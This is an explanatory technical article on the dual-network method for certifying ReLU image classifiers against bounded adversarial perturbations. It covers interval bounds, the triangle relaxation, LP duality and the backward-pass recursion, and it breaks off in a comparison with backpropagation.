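# The dual network: bounding the adversarial loss of a ReLU network with a backward pass

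## What is being bounded, and why is a bound needed?

The dual network is a method for proving that a neural-network classifier keeps its answer under every small change to an input. Ordinary image classifiers often lack this property. Someone who knows the network can change the pixels of a correctly classified picture by amounts too small to notice and get a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) showed how to rule out such examples around a given input by computing an upper bound on the classifier's loss for every input near the given one. Given bounds on the network's internal values, this computation takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

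The backward pass is based on a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The linear program replaces a much harder problem about the network itself.

### The network and its worst case

A feedforward network turns an input vector x into a vector of scores, one per class, by alternating two operations. It multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and then it applies a fixed function to each number separately. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With weights W_i and biases b_i, a network of k layers computes

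    z_1 = x
    ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i      for i = 1, …, k−1
    z_i = max(ẑ_i, 0)            for i = 2, …, k−1

The vector ẑ_i contains the pre-activations of layer i, which are the inputs to its ReLUs, and z_i contains the outputs. The last vector, ẑ_k, does not pass through a ReLU. It contains the class scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. W_i can be any linear operation, including the convolutions common in image networks.

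Without the ReLUs, the map from x to the scores would be linear, and its worst case over a simple region would be easy to find. The ReLUs make the map piecewise linear, and a few of them are enough to compute a function that no linear map can. For example, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two inputs exactly.

The perturbation set contains every input x + Δ in which each coordinate of Δ lies between −ε and ε, written ‖Δ‖_∞ ≤ ε. This set is a box centred on x. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets all the pixels change at once, each independently and by up to a tenth of the full range. The box is a convention about what the adversary may do. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls such a norm ball a threat model and warns against reading it as a theory of what people perceive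 as similar. A slightly rotated picture looks the same to a person but can lie far outside the box, and Wong and Kolter concede that a guarantee for the box gives no protection against such rotations.

Suppose x belongs to class y*, and pick one rival class. Let c be the vector with 1 in the position of y*, −1 in the position of the rival and 0 elsewhere. Then c^T ẑ_k is the true class's score minus the rival's, the margin. The quantity of interest is its smallest value over the perturbation set:

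    minimise c^T ẑ_k  over all inputs x + Δ with ‖Δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

If this minimum is positive for every rival class, the network predicts the same class for every input in the box. With ten classes, this check takes nine minimisations per image.

Training uses a loss function L, which measures how far the scores are from favouring the right class. The adversarial loss is the largest value of L(f(x + Δ), y*) over the same box, where f(x) stands for the scores ẑ_k. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between scores and grows as any margin shrinks, so lower bounds on all the margins give an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Wong and Kolter prove this as a theorem and use it for training.

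### Attacks and certificates

The obvious way to look for the worst case is to search for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts somewhere in the box and computes how the loss changes with each input coordinate. It moves every coordinate a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats:

    Δ ← clip(Δ + η · sign(∇_Δ L(f(x + Δ), y*)), −ε, ε)

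Every Δ the attack tries is a permitted perturbation, so the loss there is a lower bound on the adversarial loss. If the attack finds a misclassified input, the classifier is not robust at x. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the steps may have been badly scaled or the gradients uninformative, and a better search might have succeeded.

Wong and Kolter attacked an ordinarily trained classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) at ε = 0.1 in two ways. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, produced an error rate of 50.01%, while PGD produced 81.68%. Anyone who had run only the one-step attack would have underestimated the true error under attack by more than thirty percentage points, and could not have known this from the result. Testing more inputs does not close the gap either, because the box contains infinitely many, as Liu,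 Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

A certificate requires a proven lower bound on the margin that holds for every perturbation in the box. The certified error is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong or that lack a proof that the margin stays positive. No attack within the box can push the error rate above this share. For a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter trained with their bound, PGD reached 4.11% error and the certified error was 5.82%, so the true worst-case error lies between the two.

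Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it also never returns "unknown". The dual network is sound but incomplete, so it cannot prove that some safe networks are safe. This limitation is accepted because the exact problem is difficult.

### Why not compute the exact minimum?

Deciding whether some input in a given set drives a ReLU network's outputs into a given region is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into the network problem. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, logic and design for which no fast method is known. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published the result in *Reluplex* (2017), along with an exact verifier of the same name.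 In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and fixed them.

To argue that a "yes" answer has a short proof, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an offending input and running the network on it, but they did not show that such an input can be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repair the argument by instead guessing whether each ReLU is on (passing its value through) or off (giving zero). Once these states are fixed, every layer is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The number of ReLUs therefore makes the problem hard. With n of them, there are up to 2^n combinations of states, and a solver that splits naively on each ReLU can end up visiting them all.

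Simplifying the network in other ways helps little. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1. Certification is the complementary problem of deciding whether a property holds for every input, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) accordingly classifies it as coNP-complete. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the problem can remain hard after random noise is added to the weights, so hardness does not always depend on finely tuned weights. This result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly. All these results concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

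NP-completeness also doesn't prove that exact verification takes exponential time, because whether P equals NP remains open. Until recently, researchers could rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, but OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a subexponential algorithm. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm also offers no practical speedup, since it still amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

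Certified training needs verification to be fast. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one example for a network with 300 neurons. Exact verifiers have improved since, but training needs an answer for every example in every pass over the data.

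### Activation bounds and the triangle

The difficulty comes from the on/off states, so it helps to identify the ReLUs whose state is the same for every input in the perturbation box. Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation ẑ satisfies ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u for all these inputs. The numbers ℓ and u are called activation bounds. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always off and outputs 0, and if ℓ ≥ 0, it is always on and outputs ẑ. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it is linear over the whole box. Only the unstable neurons, those with ℓ < 0 < u, still have to be treated as nonlinear.

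The cheapest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a separate lower and upper limit for each neuron forward through the network. Let p_i and q_i be lower and upper limits on z_i, and split W_i into its positive entries W_i⁺ and its negative entries W_i⁻. The rule is

    ℓ_{i+1} = W_i⁺ p_i + W_i⁻ q_i + b_i
    u_{i+1} = W_i⁺ q_i + W_i⁻ p_i + b_i

The rule starts from p_1 = x − ε and q_1 = x + ε. To make a neuron's value as small as possible, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. After each layer, it sets p_i = max(ℓ_i, 0) and q_i = max(u_i, 0).

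The bounds are valid, but they treat neurons as if each could reach its extreme regardless of the others, and the error compounds with depth. Wong and Kolter computed them for a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two inputs, at ε = 0.05. One output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The interval rule placed it between −11.68 and 13.47. (Wong and Kolter obtain much tighter activation bounds from the dual network itself, one layer at a time.)

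For an unstable neuron, some approximation has to take the place of the kink. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between ℓ and u. It is a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

    z ≥ 0
    z ≥ ẑ
    z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The first two constraints bound the triangle from below, along the ReLU itself. The third bounds it from above, along the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The triangle is tallest at ẑ = 0, where its height is −uℓ/(u − ℓ). With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1 at that point, where the real ReLU outputs 0. The triangle's area is −uℓ/2, so halving both bounds leaves a quarter of the area. Tighter activation bounds therefore shrink the triangles of unstable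 neurons, and they also make more neurons stable.

Ehlers used the triangle relaxation inside an exact search to discard combinations of on/off states without examining each one. Wong and Kolter used the same relaxation without the search.

### A linear program whose minimum can only be too low

Putting a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU gives the following problem:

    minimise     c^T ẑ_k
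    subject to   x − ε ≤ z_1 ≤ x + ε
                 ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i                    (every layer)
                 z = 0                                      (neurons with u ≤ 0)
                 z = ẑ                                      (neurons with ℓ ≥ 0)
                 z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  (u − ℓ)z − uẑ ≤ −uℓ        (unstable neurons)

The last inequality is the triangle's upper edge, multiplied out. Everything here is linear because ℓ and u are constants, fixed before the program is written.

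When the real network runs on any input in the perturbation set, the values it produces satisfy every constraint of the linear program. The program therefore minimises the margin over a set that contains all real runs of the network, plus some combinations of values that no input can produce. These extra combinations can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a positive minimum proves robustness against that rival. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the minimum may occur at a combination that no input can produce.

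For one neuron in isolation the triangle costs nothing, since its corners all lie on the ReLU's graph and a linear objective in ẑ and z reaches its minimum at a corner. The slack appears when several neurons share inputs and no single input puts all of them at corners together. A small network makes this concrete. Let the inputs be r and s, each between −1 and 1, so that x = (0, 0) and ε = 1. Two hidden neurons compute

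    g = max(r + s, 0)
    h = max(r − s, 0)

The true class's score is always 3.5 and the rival's is g + h, so the margin is 3.5 − g − h. Both neurons are unstable because their pre-activations range from −2 to 2.

When both neurons are on, g + h = 2r, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is again at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1.5, and the network is robust. Interval bound propagation allows g = 2 and h = 2 simultaneously and returns 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, which proves nothing. The triangles give g ≤ (r + s + 2)/2 and h ≤ (r − s + 2)/2. When one adds the two, s cancels:

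    g + h ≤ r + 2 ≤ 3

The linear program's minimum of 0.5 is enough for a certificate, but it is 1 below the true minimum of 1.5. If the true class's score had been 2.5, the network would still have been robust, with a minimum margin of 0.5, but the linear program would have returned −0.5 and given no certificate.

### Weak duality

The linear program is far easier to solve than the exact problem, but it has a variable for every activation in the network and must be solved again for each example and each rival class. Wong and Kolter considered this intractable with standard solvers, so they used a lower bound on the program's minimum, which they could compute without solving the program.

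The principle shows up already with two variables:

    minimise     2a + 3b
    subject to   a + b ≥ 4
                 a + 3b ≥ 6
                 a ≥ 0,  b ≥ 0

Doubling the first constraint gives 2a + 2b ≥ 8. Since b is not negative, the objective 2a + 3b is at least as large as 2a + 2b, so it is at least 8 for every permitted a and b. We found this bound without searching for the best a and b.

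More generally, multiply the two constraints by weights y_1 and y_2, neither of them negative, and add:

    (y_1 + y_2)a + (y_1 + 3y_2)b ≥ 4y_1 + 6y_2

The left side stays at or below the objective as long as y_1 + y_2 ≤ 2 and y_1 + 3y_2 ≤ 3. Weights that meet these conditions are called dual feasible, and weak duality is the fact that any such pair makes 4y_1 + 6y_2 a lower bound on the minimum. The dual problem is to find the pair that gives the highest bound. The best pair is y_1 = 1.5 and y_2 = 0.5, which gives a bound of 9. The objective equals 9 at a = 3, b = 1, so 9 is the minimum. Other feasible weights give valid but weaker bounds. Weights that break the conditions can give a false bound. For example, y_1 = 2 and y_2 = 1 would give 14, which is above the minimum.

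The same reasoning carries over to the network's linear program, with one addition: a constraint that is an equation, such as ẑ_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, may take a weight of either sign. The two-input network has already supplied an example. Adding the upper edges of its two triangles, each with weight one, and then using r ≤ 1 produced the bound of 0.5 without a solver. For any network the quantities line up as

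    value of any dual feasible point ≤ minimum of the linear program
        ≤ true minimum margin ≤ margin at any input an attack finds

If the lower bound is positive, the certificate is valid, even if the dual variables used to compute it are far from optimal. In a network with thousands of neurons, these variables must satisfy thousands of constraints. Wong and Kolter's dual network satisfies them by construction, using a backward pass through the original weight matrices.

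## How does the dual of the linear program become a network run backwards?

In the two-variable example, a pair of weights on the constraints gave a valid bound only if it met two conditions. Such weights are usually called multipliers, which also distinguishes them from the network's own weights. The network's linear program has one condition for every input coordinate and every activation. The conditions on one layer involve only the multipliers for that layer and the next, so we can solve them layer by layer with simple arithmetic, starting at the output. Wong and Kolter state the result as their Theorem 1, which takes the activation bounds ℓ and u as given.

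### A multiplier for every constraint

Write each constraint so that its left side is zero or negative at every permitted point, and put its multiplier beside it:

    ẑ_{i+1} − W_i z_i − b_i = 0        ν_{i+1}, either sign
    z_1 − x − ε ≤ 0                    ξ⁺ ≥ 0
    −z_1 + x − ε ≤ 0                   ξ⁻ ≥ 0
    −z ≤ 0                             μ ≥ 0    (unstable neurons)
    ẑ − z ≤ 0                          τ ≥ 0    (unstable neurons)
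    (u − ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ ≤ 0             λ ≥ 0    (unstable neurons)

The vector ν_{i+1} has one entry for each neuron in layer i+1, and ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ have one entry for each input coordinate. Every unstable neuron has its own μ, τ and λ, one for each side of its triangle. Stable neurons need no multipliers beyond ν, because one can substitute z = 0 or z = ẑ directly.

Now multiply each left side by its multiplier and add everything to the margin. The result is the Lagrangian:

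    L = c^T ẑ_k + Σ_i ν_{i+1}^T (ẑ_{i+1} − W_i z_i − b_i)
        + (ξ⁺)^T (z_1 − x − ε) + (ξ⁻)^T (−z_1 + x − ε)
        + Σ_unstable [ −μz + τ(ẑ − z) + λ((u − ℓ)z − uẑ + uℓ) ]

At a permitted point, all the added terms are zero or negative, so L is at most the margin there. The smallest value of L over all z and ẑ, permitted or not, is therefore a lower bound on the linear program's minimum.

This smallest value is easy to find because L is linear in z and ẑ, which can now take any value. If any variable has a nonzero coefficient, L can fall without limit and the bound is −∞. The useful multipliers therefore make every coefficient zero, which is the same as setting the derivatives of L to zero. L then equals its constant part everywhere, and that constant is the bound.

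### From the output back to the input

The class scores ẑ_k appear in L twice, with coefficients c and ν_k. Their sum must be zero, which fixes the starting value:

    ν_k = −c

A hidden activation z_i enters the equation for the next layer, where its coefficient is −W_i^T ν_{i+1}. It is convenient to name this product without the minus sign:

    ν̂_i = W_i^T ν_{i+1}

The forward network uses W_i to turn the values of layer i into those of layer i+1. The transpose of W_i turns one number per neuron of layer i+1 into one number per neuron of layer i, so the multipliers are computed in the opposite direction. ν_{i+1} determines ν̂_i, and ν_i can then be found for each neuron separately.

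If the neuron is always off, z is 0 and drops out. The only term left with ẑ is νẑ, so ν = 0. If the neuron is always on, z equals ẑ and their joint coefficient is ν − ν̂, so ν = ν̂. For an unstable neuron, z and ẑ are separate variables and each has to have a zero coefficient:

    from z:    (u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂
    from ẑ:    ν = uλ − τ

The appendix of Wong and Kolter's paper has μ instead of τ in the second equation. It has to be τ, because μ belongs to the constraint z ≥ 0, which does not contain ẑ. The error does not affect their final formula, but it would give the free number α the wrong meaning.

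To solve the two equations, split ν̂ into its positive part [ν̂]_+ = max(ν̂, 0) and its negative part [ν̂]_- = max(−ν̂, 0), so that ν̂ = [ν̂]_+ − [ν̂]_-. Let the upper edge of the triangle take care of the positive part and the two lower edges share the negative part, in a proportion α between 0 and 1:

    λ = [ν̂]_+ / (u − ℓ)
    τ = α[ν̂]_-
    μ = (1 − α)[ν̂]_-

Substituting these into ν = uλ − τ gives the rule for unstable neurons, and with it the whole recursion of Theorem 1:

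    ν_k = −c
    ν̂_i = W_i^T ν_{i+1}                        for i = k−1, …, 1
    ν = 0                                      (neurons with u ≤ 0)
    ν = ν̂                                      (neurons with ℓ ≥ 0)
    ν = u/(u − ℓ) · [ν̂]_+ − α[ν̂]_-             (unstable neurons)

This recursion has the form of a feedforward network. Its input is −c, its weight matrices are the transposes of the original ones in reverse order, and it applies a fixed function to each number between one matrix and the next. Wong and Kolter compare the function for unstable neurons to a leaky ReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Here the slope is u/(u − ℓ) for positive inputs and α for negative ones. The biases are not used in the recursion, only in computing the value of the bound.

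### Why any α gives a valid bound

A valid bound requires μ, τ and λ to be nonnegative and the two equations to hold. Since u − ℓ is positive, λ is never negative. For α between 0 and 1, neither τ nor μ is negative. The first equation holds because

    (u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = [ν̂]_+ − (1 − α)[ν̂]_- − α[ν̂]_- = ν̂

and the second holds because the rule for ν came from it. Even a random α for every unstable neuron therefore gives a proven lower bound on the margin. In an ordinary linear program, finding any dual feasible point can be as hard as solving the program. The dual network produces one for each setting of α.

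The number α also has a geometric meaning. Multiplying z ≥ 0 by μ and z ≥ ẑ by τ and adding the results gives (μ + τ)z ≥ τẑ. Divided by μ + τ, this is

    z ≥ αẑ

so α is the slope of a single line that bounds the ReLU from below. At α = 0 the line is flat, at α = 1 it is the line z = ẑ, and in between it passes under both arms of the ReLU and touches them at the origin. A slope outside this range would break the proof. With α = 1.5, for example, the line would require an output of at least 1.5 at ẑ = 1, where the ReLU's output is 1, and the multiplier μ would be negative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, write out the same Lagrangian and likewise define α as the share of the weight that falls on z ≥ ẑ.

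### The value of the bound

With all the coefficients at zero, L reduces to its constant terms:

    −Σ_i ν_{i+1}^T b_i − (x + ε)^T ξ⁺ + (x − ε)^T ξ⁻ + Σ_unstable uℓλ

The coefficient of the input z_1 must also be zero, so ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂_1. The terms with ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ then equal −x^T ν̂_1 minus ε times the sum of all entries of ξ⁺ and ξ⁻. To subtract as little as possible, we set ξ⁺ to the positive part of ν̂_1 and ξ⁻ to its negative part. The sum is then ‖ν̂_1‖_1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂_1.

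The last sum simplifies as well. When ν̂ is positive, uλ is exactly ν, and when ν̂ is negative, λ is zero and ν is zero or negative. In both cases uℓλ = ℓ[ν]_+. The bound is therefore

    J = −Σ_i ν_{i+1}^T b_i − x^T ν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖_1 + Σ_unstable ℓ[ν]_+

The formula is easiest to understand when the network has no unstable neurons in the box. The network is then linear there, and its margin at an input z_1 is −ν̂_1^T z_1 − Σ ν_{i+1}^T b_i. The first two terms of J are this margin at the unperturbed input x. The third term is the largest reduction the adversary can cause, by moving every coordinate of x by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The fourth term is zero because it sums over unstable neurons, so J is the exact minimum of the margin over the box.

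Unstable neurons change the first three terms, because the backward pass now multiplies by slopes such as u/(u − ℓ) and α instead of 0 or 1. They also add the fourth term, which is never positive because ℓ is negative. In terms of ν̂, the charge for one neuron is

    ℓ[ν]_+ = −[ν̂]_+ · ( −uℓ/(u − ℓ) )

and the factor in brackets is the height of the triangle at ẑ = 0. A positive ν̂ means that the bound on the margin falls as the neuron's output grows. The bound must then allow for the largest output that the relaxation permits, and the upper edge of the triangle lies above the origin by exactly this height. A negative ν̂ means that small outputs are the harmful ones. The lower line z ≥ αẑ passes through the origin, so it adds no constant and the neuron incurs no charge of its own.

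The amount a neuron subtracts from J depends strongly on how close the neuron is to being stable. Raising ℓ from −2 to −0.2 while u stays at 2 lowers the height from 1 to about 0.18. In the earlier two-input network, whose margin is 3.5 − g − h, the two neurons lower J by 1 each and the box lowers it by another 1, so J is 0.5, the same as the linear program's minimum.

### Perturbations measured in other norms

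TheQUANTITY ε, the size of the perturbation, appears directly in J only in the term ε‖ν̂_1‖_1, which is the largest value of ν̂_1^T Δ when every coordinate of Δ lies between −ε and ε. A different limit on Δ changes this maximum but not the rest of the derivation.

Suppose the limit is ‖Δ‖_p ≤ ε, where ‖Δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |Δ_j|^p. Hölder's inequality gives the maximum as ε‖ν̂_1‖_q with

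    1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with exponent q is called the dual norm of the one with exponent p. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most ε (p = 2), the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length of ν̂_1. If the absolute changes to all coordinates sum to at most ε (p = 1), the adversary does best to change only the most sensitive coordinate, by ε, and the penalty is ε times the largest absolute entry of ν̂_1. For ν̂_1 = (3, −4), the penalty is 7ε for the box, 5ε for the Euclidean ball and 4ε for the limit on the sum.

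Wong and Kolter mention this extension but run their experiments only with the box. Wong, Metzen and colleagues prove it for any norm in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), and point out that other input sets work too, as long as one can bound the largest value of ν̂_1^T z_1 over the set. The activation bounds ℓ and u must also hold over the new set. Bounds computed for a Euclidean ball may be false for the box of the same ε, which is larger, and the resulting J would then not be a guaranteed bound.

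### Can the upper and lower edges both be tight?

The argument so far shows that every α gives a lower bound. Theorem 1 is the stronger claim that maximising J over all α is the dual of the linear program. If so, the best α would reach the program's minimum, because a linear program with a finite minimum has the same optimal value as its dual. The argument does not prove this, since it leaves out multipliers with both λ and μ + τ positive at the same neuron. Such multipliers can also satisfy the two equations, because adding the same amount to (u − ℓ)λ and to μ + τ leaves ν̂ unchanged.

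Wong and Kolter rule them out with complementary slackness, which says that at an optimal solution, only a constraint that holds with equality (a tight constraint) can have a positive multiplier. They argue that the upper edge of the triangle and a lower edge cannot both be tight, because ẑ would then lie outside its bounds. But the upper edge meets the lower edge z = 0 at ẑ = ℓ, and the lower edge z = ẑ at ẑ = u. Both corners lie within the bounds, so complementary slackness does not exclude positive multipliers on both of the edges that meet there.

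With these extra multipliers, putting weight on both an upper and a lower edge is the same as using one of the activation bounds as a constraint. The upper edge is the constraint z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). Adding it to z ≥ 0 gives ẑ ≥ ℓ, and adding it to z ≥ ẑ gives ẑ ≤ u.

This brings no gain if the rest of the linear program already enforces the activation bounds. If the relaxed constraints on the earlier layers imply ẑ ≥ ℓ, some combination of them proves ẑ ≥ ℓ or something stronger, and this combination can replace the double weight without lowering the bound. The replacements start at the last hidden layer and work backwards. Each one changes only the multipliers of earlier constraints, so no double weight returns to a layer already treated. In the first hidden layer, the bounds follow from the input box alone. At the end no double weights remain, and the dual network with the best α attains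 the linear program's minimum.

The condition holds for the activation bounds that Wong and Kolter use, because they compute each layer's bounds from the relaxation of the layers before it. It also holds for interval bounds, which are looser. It can fail when ℓ and u come from another source, such as an exact solver that excludes values the relaxation would allow.

A small network shows the loss. Let the input r lie between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron has pre-activation r. A second has pre-activation r + 1, so it is always on, and its output is the margin, whose minimum is 0. Suppose we impose r ≥ −0.5 from outside by setting the first neuron's bounds to ℓ = −0.5 and u = 1. Its triangle contains no point with r below −0.5, so the linear program's minimum rises to 0.5. In the dual network, the first neuron has ν̂ = 0 because the margin does not depend on its output, so ν = 0 for every α and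 J stays at 0. The bound would be 0.5 with λ = 1 and μ = 1.5 at this neuron, but the recursion never produces those values.

The bound of 0 is still correct, so the gap in the proof never leads to a false certificate, but it can make the dual network weaker than the linear program it came from. Salman and colleagues close the gap by keeping ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u as an explicit restriction when they minimise the Lagrangian. They prove that an upper and a lower multiplier then never both need to be positive, and that the dual reaches the minimum of the relaxed problem for any preset activation bounds, loose or tight. However, ν becomes a free variable at every unstable neuron instead of being tied to ν̂ by a formula. Theorem 1 corresponds to choosing ν greedily, to maximise each neuron's own contribution to the bound.

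Exact verifiers that split on the state of a ReLU routinely add constraints from outside. In the tiny network, the case r ≥ 0 has a minimum margin of 1. The first neuron is always on in this case, but its ν̂ is still 0, so the plain dual network again returns 0. Wang and colleagues give each such constraint its own multiplier β ≥ 0, which enters the backward pass at the constrained neuron. Setting β = 1 raises the bound in this example to 1.

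Wong and Kolter also discuss the division between μ and τ in their proof. By complementary slackness, the best α is 1 if the linear program's solution has ẑ > 0 at the neuron and 0 if ẑ < 0. Intermediate values can be necessary only if ẑ is zero, which they expect to be relatively rare. The theorem allows every α in the range, so it does not depend on this expectation.

### Fixing the lower slope

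Instead of searching for the best α, Wong and Kolter set it to the slope of the triangle's upper edge:

    α = u/(u − ℓ)

Positive and negative values of ν̂ then have the same slope, and the rule for unstable neurons becomes ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂. All three kinds of neuron now multiply ν̂ by a constant, which is 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ). If D_i is the diagonal matrix with these constants for layer i, the entire backward pass is a product of matrices:

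    ν̂_1 = −W_1^T D_2 W_2^T D_3 ⋯ D_{k−1} W_{k−1}^T c

With the fixed slope, the same matrices work for every objective c, including those for all the rival classes at once. Any other α would make the factor for an unstable neuron depend on the sign of its ν̂, and therefore on c. The bound J is still nonlinear because it contains absolute values and positive parts.

Wong and Kolter offer a second reason for the choice, based on conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max_x (y^T x − f(x)). To apply it here, leave out μ, τ and λ and minimise over the triangle directly. The terms of L that involve one unstable neuron are νẑ − ν̂z, and their minimum over the triangle is −h, where h is the largest value of ν̂z − νẑ. This h is a conjugate, with f equal to zero on the triangle and infinite outside it. A linear function takes its maximum over a triangle at a corner, and the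 corners (0, 0), (ℓ, 0) and (u, u) give

    h = max{ 0, −ℓν, u(ν̂ − ν) }

Each unstable neuron lowers the bound by h, so a smaller h gives a tighter bound. For positive ν̂, h is smallest where the last two entries are equal, at ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂, which matches the slope in Theorem 1.

For negative ν̂, the theorem has ν = αν̂, and the conjugate gives no reason to prefer one permitted α to another. In the corner formula, the second entry is −ℓαν̂ and the third is u(1 − α)ν̂. Neither can be positive when ν̂ is negative and α is between 0 and 1, so h = 0 for every α in that range. Wong and Kolter argue instead that u/(u − ℓ) is the largest α that does not worsen the bound, because a larger one adds a positive term to the maximum along the upper edge. That term does appear, but the total along the edge is still at most zero, and the corner at the origin already gives zero.

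Wong and colleagues later published a simplified derivation that does lead to a single slope. They let ẑ run along the whole infinite line through the triangle's upper edge instead of stopping at ℓ and u. The maximum is then infinite unless ν̂z − νẑ is constant along the line, which forces ν = u/(u − ℓ) · ν̂ whether ν̂ is positive or negative. But extending the line beyond the activation bounds loosens the relaxation further, which the triangle does not require. They also say that using linear rules trades tightness for computational efficiency, which is the better justification for the fixed slope.

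This choice also makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge, so the relaxation of the neuron becomes a parallelogram containing the triangle. The slope is near 0 when the neuron is off over most of its range (about 0.05 for ℓ = −2 and u = 0.1) and near 1 when it is on over most of its range (about 0.95 for ℓ = −0.1 and u = 2). The drawback is that the lower line allows negative outputs when ẑ is negative, which no ReLU can produce. With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, it allows outputs down to −1.

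## Why does the dual network reuse the original architecture?

The backward pass uses the original weight matrices for two reasons. First, the dual of any linear program contains the transpose of the program's matrix of constraint coefficients. Second, for a feedforward network, that matrix is mostly zeros because each constraint involves only neighbouring layers.

### A chain of constraints

Take a network with two hidden layers. Its constraints, apart from the input box, contain these variables:

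    ẑ_2 = W_1 z_1 + b_1              z_1 and ẑ_2
    ReLU constraints of layer 2      ẑ_2 and z_2
    ẑ_3 = W_2 z_2 + b_2              z_2 and ẑ_3
    ReLU constraints of layer 3      ẑ_3 and z_3
    ẑ_4 = W_3 z_3 + b_3              z_3 and ẑ_4

Every line shares one variable with the line above it and one with the line below it, so the constraints form a chain. The dual has one condition per variable, and this condition involves only the multipliers of the constraints that contain the variable. The conditions therefore form a chain too:

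    ẑ_4      ν_4 = −c
    z_3      ν̂_3 = W_3^T ν_4
    ẑ_3      ν_3 follows from ν̂_3, neuron by neuron
    z_2      ν̂_2 = W_2^T ν_3
    ẑ_2      ν_2 follows from ν̂_2, neuron by neuron
    z_1      ν̂_1 = W_1^T ν_2

The transpose appears because a neuron's value and its multiplier depend on different connections. The forward pass computes the value by summing over the neuron's incoming connections, whose weights form a row of the weight matrix. The condition on the multiplier sums over the equations that contain the neuron's output. These correspond to its outgoing connections, whose weights form a column of the next matrix.

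The dual network runs through the layers in reverse because it starts from the objective c, which is defined on the output, whereas a forward pass starts from a given input. Nothing fixes ν̂_1 in advance, since the multipliers of the input box can match any value it takes.

The link ν̂_i = W_i^T ν_{i+1} also depends on leaving z_i unrestricted when minimising the Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Duality that instead keeps every z_i between fixed limits during the minimisation. The multiplier on the ReLU equation can then differ from the transposed product, with a penalty equal to the size of the difference times half the width of the interval for z_i. An optimiser then has to choose the multipliers of each layer as free variables, and they no longer form a network.

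### Convolutions and biases

A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights recur in every row. Applying the filter (3, −1) to four inputs gives three outputs, and the transpose turns three multipliers into four:

    forward:      (3z_1 − z_2,  3z_2 − z_3,  3z_3 − z_4)
    transposed:   (3ν_1,  −ν_1 + 3ν_2,  −ν_2 + 3ν_3,  −ν_3)

The second operation is a transposed convolution, which uses the same filter to spread each number over the positions that contributed to it. Deep-learning software already includes this operation because ordinary training uses it to compute gradients.

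Wong and Kolter's digit classifier has two convolutional layers that each halve the image's resolution, followed by two fully connected layers. Its layer sizes, from input to output, are 784, 3,136, 1,568, 100 and 10. The dual network has the same sizes in reverse order. It uses the classifier's weights and adds none of its own. For the first convolution, both networks need only the 256 filter weights instead of the full matrix, which would have about 2.5 million entries.

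Biases do not appear in the recursion because duality turns the constants in the original constraints into coefficients of the dual objective. It also turns the coefficients of the original objective into constants in the dual constraints. The terms b_i, x and ε therefore move from the constraints into J, while the vector c moves from the objective to the start of the recursion. Biases still affect the recursion indirectly, since changing a bias shifts a neuron's activation bounds and can change its slope.

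### Comparison with backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing how a network's output changes with each of its internal values. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Applied to the margin c^T ẑ_k at the input x, it differs from the fixed-slope dual network in two places:

                     backpropagation at x       dual network
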